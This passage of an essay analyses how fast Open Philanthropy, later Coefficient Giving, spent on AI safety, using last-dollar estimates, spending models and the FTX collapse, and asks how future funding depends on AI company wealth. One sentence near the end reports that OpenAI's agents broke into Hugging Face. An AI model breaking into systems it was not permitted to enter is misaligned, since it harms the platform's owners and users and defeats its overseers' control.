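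| Faster vaccines and antivirals (Cotra) | $20 billion | $25,000 |

Cotra's programme is near the top of NunoSempere's cost range for the vast project, but this is weaker evidence of waste than it looks, because his project assumes that catastrophe is otherwise certain. If the initial risk were 10%, the same effort would remove a tenth as much risk, so it would cost about $30 billion per 0.01 percentage points. A programme aimed at a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year will look expensive per percentage point even if it halves that risk.

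The table also shows that the dispute over future generations matters only for work that costs more than $4 billion per 0.01 percentage points of risk reduced, as Cotra's programme does. At that price, a donor who gives no weight to anyone unborn would break even between reducing risk and funding global health. If Zhang's guess is right, the grants on offer in 2021 cost at most $1,250 per living person's life saved, so they beat global health even for that donor.

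MacAskill put Good Ventures' potential assets at $11 billion. If it costs $20 billion to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, that money would reduce it by 0.0055 points. If it costs $100 million, and that cost stayed constant as the money was spent, the reduction would be 1.1 points.

### The estimate for AI

By January 2021 Cotra had begun a second estimate, focused on AI, that might have narrowed the gap. She was trying to imagine ten interventions that could each take a tenth of the money, as a best guess at how Open Philanthropy would really spend most of it. Ten smaller programmes would each run into diminishing returns later than the single huge programme in the biosecurity estimate, so the last dollar should do more good.

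AI was harder to estimate than vaccines, where Cotra could assume that the technology was coming and count the months gained. An estimate for AI needs an account of how AI would cause a catastrophe and how a grant would prevent it. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread, Cotra (2021) said that she was working on such accounts and on what the "last long-termist dollar" would buy. She added that evidence was of limited help because facts about AI took a lot of effort to collect and were hard to connect to the distant future, and anything she learned in 2021 was fairly likely to be out of date a year later.

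When someone in the thread asked Cotra what she would do with $10 billion, she replied that there weren't $10 billion worth of opportunities she would be excited to fund at the time. She expected more and better ones in the medium term, so she thought it made sense to save the marginal dollar. For her estimate, she would therefore have had to put a value on grants that nobody could yet make.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an estimate of what its last dollar would buy if spent on reducing existential risk. Its staff biography of Ajeya Cotra lists an earlier project on the expected returns to funding different areas of global catastrophic risk, but gives no figures.

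The nearest public substitute is a rough model by NunoSempere. He guessed that the whole AI safety community had so far reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, and divided the community's cost by that reduction to get between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per 0.01 percentage points. Even the highest figure is one-sixteenth of Cotra's floor, but it is almost 700 times the lowest, and SoGive, the charity evaluator that commissioned the work, doubted several of the inputs. The estimate is also an average over a small field's early years, while the last dollar would be spent after billions more. NunoSempere wasn't sure that the community had reduced the risk at all, because drawing attention to how powerful AI could become may have encouraged less scrupulous people to build it.

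## Did last-dollar reasoning slow or speed the funding of AI safety?

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to reduce risks from AI in August 2015. Seven years later, the total was still small. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) gives two figures for that total, $157 million and $243.5 million. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million.

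A high value for the last dollar could explain the slow start, since a funder that expects to do a great deal of good with its money later should turn down most proposals now, including good ones. But a shortage of good proposals could also explain it. In that case, the funder would approve every good proposal and still have money left, and lowering its bar would barely change its spending.

### Few grants to make

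In December 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, at 10% or more within 20 years. He thought that several years later there might be billions of dollars' worth of good grants for reducing its risks. That was a reason to save money, but he had seen few grants to make in the field so far, and Open Philanthropy's giving across all causes was well under its 5% budget. Open Philanthropy was itself trying to build up the people and organisations the field lacked.

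Cotra described the same shortage in January 2021, in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. She said the longtermist side of Open Philanthropy wanted to fund everything better than its last dollar but couldn't find enough grants that met that bar. On this evidence, most of what Open Philanthropy saved in those years was money it couldn't find good grants for.

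Last-dollar reasoning may still have slowed AI safety funding indirectly. Cotra expected spending to peak five or ten years before transformative AI, so the right pace depended on when transformative AI would arrive. Her 2020 forecast had a median of 2050, which puts the peak between 2040 and 2045. If transformative AI arrives in 2030 instead, spending should have peaked between 2020 and 2025, when Open Philanthropy was giving the field much less than it gives now.

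The forecast also matters because a shortage of good grants is partly the funder's own doing. A foundation can let the field grow at its own speed if it expects to need a large one in 2040, but if it expects to need one in 2028, it has to hire grantmakers and look for founders.

### The bar goes up

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The foundation its leaders supported had quickly become a major funder of longtermist work, and its grantees now needed other funders. Karnofsky paused most new longtermist commitments at Open Philanthropy, including those on AI, for what he hoped would be about a month. Open Philanthropy honoured its existing commitments and kept making some urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear any new bar.

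Losing a like-minded donor raises the bar for grants. Karnofsky also gave that year's fall in Open Philanthropy's assets and the growing number of people doing longtermist work as reasons for a higher bar.

To set the new bar, staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made, and sorted them into tiers. Karnofsky estimated what Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its longtermist money had to last 20 to 50 years, assuming that longtermist work would get 30–50% of the total. He then looked for the tier at which spending came to a sensible amount. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own recent longtermist grants, by value, would have passed outright, and another 30% would have passed under certain conditions, such as needing little staff time to investigate. His point estimate was that 55% of the money would have met the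 new standard.

This is the clearest case on record of the bar, rather than a shortage of grants, holding back money for AI safety. Even then, Karnofsky expected longtermist funding to stay level or rise, because so many good projects had lost their other source of money.

The bar came from informal judgement rather than an estimate of what the last dollar would achieve. Karnofsky agreed that such an estimate would be the ideal way to set it, but he had tried this and seen others try it, and the results had never persuaded him to depart from his more informal judgements. Cotra's estimate for AI was still unpublished. Open Philanthropy was therefore using the ranking part of the last-dollar rule without putting a value on anything it ranked.

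The resulting pace was cautious. At a 5% return, a funder that spends 8% of its starting capital every year runs out of money in about 20 years, and one that spends 5.5% runs out in about 50. Karnofsky said that spending under the new bar could roughly double before it would exhaust the money in 20 years. That implies spending about 4% a year, so capital earning 5% would keep growing.

Some readers asked why a funder who took short AI timelines seriously would plan for 20 years. Karnofsky answered that extra capital might be very useful in a "crunch time" just before transformative AI, when it would be much clearer what to do. He added that even a 10–25% chance of a longer wait was some reason not to spend everything quickly. He said a faster pace would be justified if the grants just below the bar were good enough, but after looking over the ranking he didn't think they were.

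The first two points justify keeping a reserve. They are weaker reasons for spending less than the return on capital, since a ten-year plan would have allowed about 13% a year, more than three times as much. His case therefore depends mostly on his judgement of the grants, which nobody outside Open Philanthropy could check because it didn't publish the ranking.

### From $168 million to $1 billion

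There was still a shortage of grants. Favaloro, who by then made Open Philanthropy's grants in technical AI safety, responded to a complaint that it had given the field surprisingly little. He agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held funding back too much over the previous year or two. But when his team looked for projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready for money.

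Spending then rose very fast. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, gives these figures for commitments:

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | over $150 million by September |

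One reason was that transformative AI now seemed likely to come sooner, perhaps within a few years. Another was that Coefficient Giving expected a wave of new donors, though it didn't know how much they would give or when. It wanted organisations to have time to hire and plan so they could use that money well, so it judged that money received today was worth more than money received in two years.

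These are all last-dollar arguments, and in 2026 they all favoured spending faster. If AI arrives sooner, opportunities to influence it expire sooner. The expected donors and the time needed to hire were also reasons for that summer's increase in giving to global health.

Coefficient Giving also changed how it found and approved grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A $10 million grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, took 12 days from the first conversation. Staff encouraged existing grantees to propose bigger plans, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. The largest AI safety grant so far was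 $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. A programme called Project Tailwind looks for people who might start new organisations.

This suggests that the earlier shortage was partly within the funder's control, since some of the new grants exist because the funder asked for them. But the field was much smaller in 2018, and a funder offering $160 million for a new alignment laboratory that year might not have found anyone able to run it.

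Coefficient Giving says that staff time is now the main thing keeping it from doing more, and it expects to keep refusing many good proposals to focus on the most important ones. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guesses that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. If together they direct $1 billion a year, that averages $17–33 million each.

### Was the earlier pace too slow?

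Cook and Corlouer had argued for faster spending in October 2022, a few weeks before FTX collapsed. Their model has a single funder with $4 billion for reducing the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. Each year the funder spends some of the money on safety research and some on influence over the companies building AI, and invests the rest. The model looks for the spending schedule that makes this quantity as large as possible:

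U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the chance that AGI arrives at time t, Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then, and d is a discount rate of 2% a year, mainly to account for other catastrophes that could make the work useless. Q rises with the research and influence the funder has built up, following an S-shaped curve in which the first efforts make little difference, the next ones make a lot, and then the gains level off. Returns diminish steeply within each year. Doubling a year's spending on research produces only 23% more new research, and doubling a year's spending on influence produces only 15% more new influence.

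The table gives the share of capital that the model's funder should spend each year, on average, up to 2030.

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 25% | about 30% | about 35% |
| 2040 | about 18% | about 12% | about 8% |
| 2050 | about 15% | about 10% | about 5% |

If AGI is close and safety is hard, the funder has to spend heavily right away to reach the steep part of the curve. If safety is hard but AGI is decades away, the funder does better by letting the money grow first. Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at 3% of capital or less, below every figure in the table. The harm from spending slowly varied a lot by scenario, though. The best schedule was 39% better than steady spending of 4% a year in the 2030 scenario of medium difficulty, but less than 2% better when AGI was due around 2050 and safety was hard.

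The model's roughly 40 inputs were rough estimates, and Cook says he spent as little as five minutes on some. The model counts $32.3 billion as the wealth of effective altruist donors, but $17 billion of that belonged to FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and soon vanished. His fortune was also why the model assumed that money was growing by 20% a year. Without it, the historical rate would have been about 6%. But Cook and Corlouer had also tried growth of only 5%, and the recommended spending rate, though lower, was still above the actual spending rate.

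A reader commenting on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* noticed that the heaviest spending came after the single most likely date for AGI, and wondered whether this showed that something was wrong with the model. A more damaging problem, because it affects the main recommendation, is the model's assumption that money buys research on the same terms every year. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that real funders seemed to lack both staff to vet projects and projects that could absorb large sums. The model's case for spending 12% a year rather than 3% therefore depends on there having been enough to fund, which the model can't establish.

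In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimated the value of better forecasts. A funder who is almost certain that AGI is a medium distance away does 40% better by changing its spending if it learns that AGI is close, and 20% better if it learns that AGI is far away. Expecting AGI too late is therefore the worse mistake in this model.

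Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has accused Open Philanthropy of making that mistake. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), he wrote that before ChatGPT it had based its funding on two bad beliefs: that AGI was probably at least 30 years off, and that the chance of AI ruining everything was below 10%. He asked for evidence that anyone there who disagreed with those beliefs had controlled substantial money.

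One researcher, who had worked at a centre that Open Philanthropy funded, thought a 30-year timeline and a 10% risk roughly summarised its views in 2020. But he doubted that these views had much effect on grants for technical research, because people mostly want to prepare for scenarios in which AI comes soon, where they have more chance of changing the outcome. He didn't know whether Open Philanthropy had been unwilling to fund efforts to convince people that AI was closer or more dangerous, but he didn't remember many such projects being ready for funding in 2020. In another reply to Yudkowsky's post, a commenter estimated that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work that assumed shorter timelines and higher risks than those figures.

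These replies are mostly about what the grants were for. A funder can aim every grant at a world in which AGI arrives in ten years and still save most of its money because it expects AGI to take thirty. Only the remark about the lack of projects bears on how much Open Philanthropy spent, and it concerns just one kind of work.

Yudkowsky answered that when funders think the danger is distant and pay for papers just in case, the papers tend to do more harm than good. Another participant called this a poor description of the staff's attitudes. If Yudkowsky is right, funders with those beliefs would have made things worse by giving more money sooner. His argument supports different grants, or a different funder, more than a faster pace.

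Waiting may also have made financial sense. Karnofsky once suggested that individual donors might set money aside in investments likely to grow a lot if AI became much more capable. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, so some of the couple's unspent money did grow in this way. But investment gains can't replace five years that an organisation could have spent training researchers. The most convincing complaint about the early years is that Open Philanthropy was slow to hire grantmakers and start new organisations, even though doing so would have used little of its capital and left its options open.

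### Money that depends on AI companies

In September 2026 Berger, by then Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026) wrote in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Olson (2026) predicted in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the two listings would create the world's largest charitable organisations.

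Anthropic listed on 19 November at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. It is unknown how much of this will go to AI safety. If a twentieth of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, about twice Coefficient Giving's pace in 2026. The field would then again be short of grants to make and of people to assess them.

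The money could also lose much of its value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted said that Claude's estimate was 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that the field's existing big donors, including Moskovitz, also have much of their wealth tied to AI.

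An 80% fall would cut the co-founders' $112 billion to about $22 billion. At a 10% probability, the expected loss is only 8%, which by itself is little reason to change plans. But the loss would hit nearly every donor at once, just after their grantees had hired for a much bigger budget. FTX's grantees went through something similar in 2022, but they could still apply to Open Philanthropy.

Another of Chen's commenters thought a crash might not matter much, because funding could be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. That depends on how quickly returns diminish. If total funding falls by 80% and n is 1, the marginal dollar does five times as much good, so the commenter is right only if the crash also cuts the value of safety work to less than a fifth of what it was. If n is 0.5, the threshold is 45%. A stall that delayed dangerous AI by decades might reduce the value that much,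 but a crash caused by competition or regulation might not slow AI much.

For a funder whose savings are mostly in AI shares, the risk of a crash is a reason to give sooner and to pay for several years in advance, because money that has reached a grantee no longer depends on the share price. Giving early would also help with Stan's concern about independence, which is that the money for scrutinizing AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Redwood's chief scientist, for example, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

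Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne. Grantees hiring now will have to commit to salaries before anyone knows how much of the expected money will arrive.
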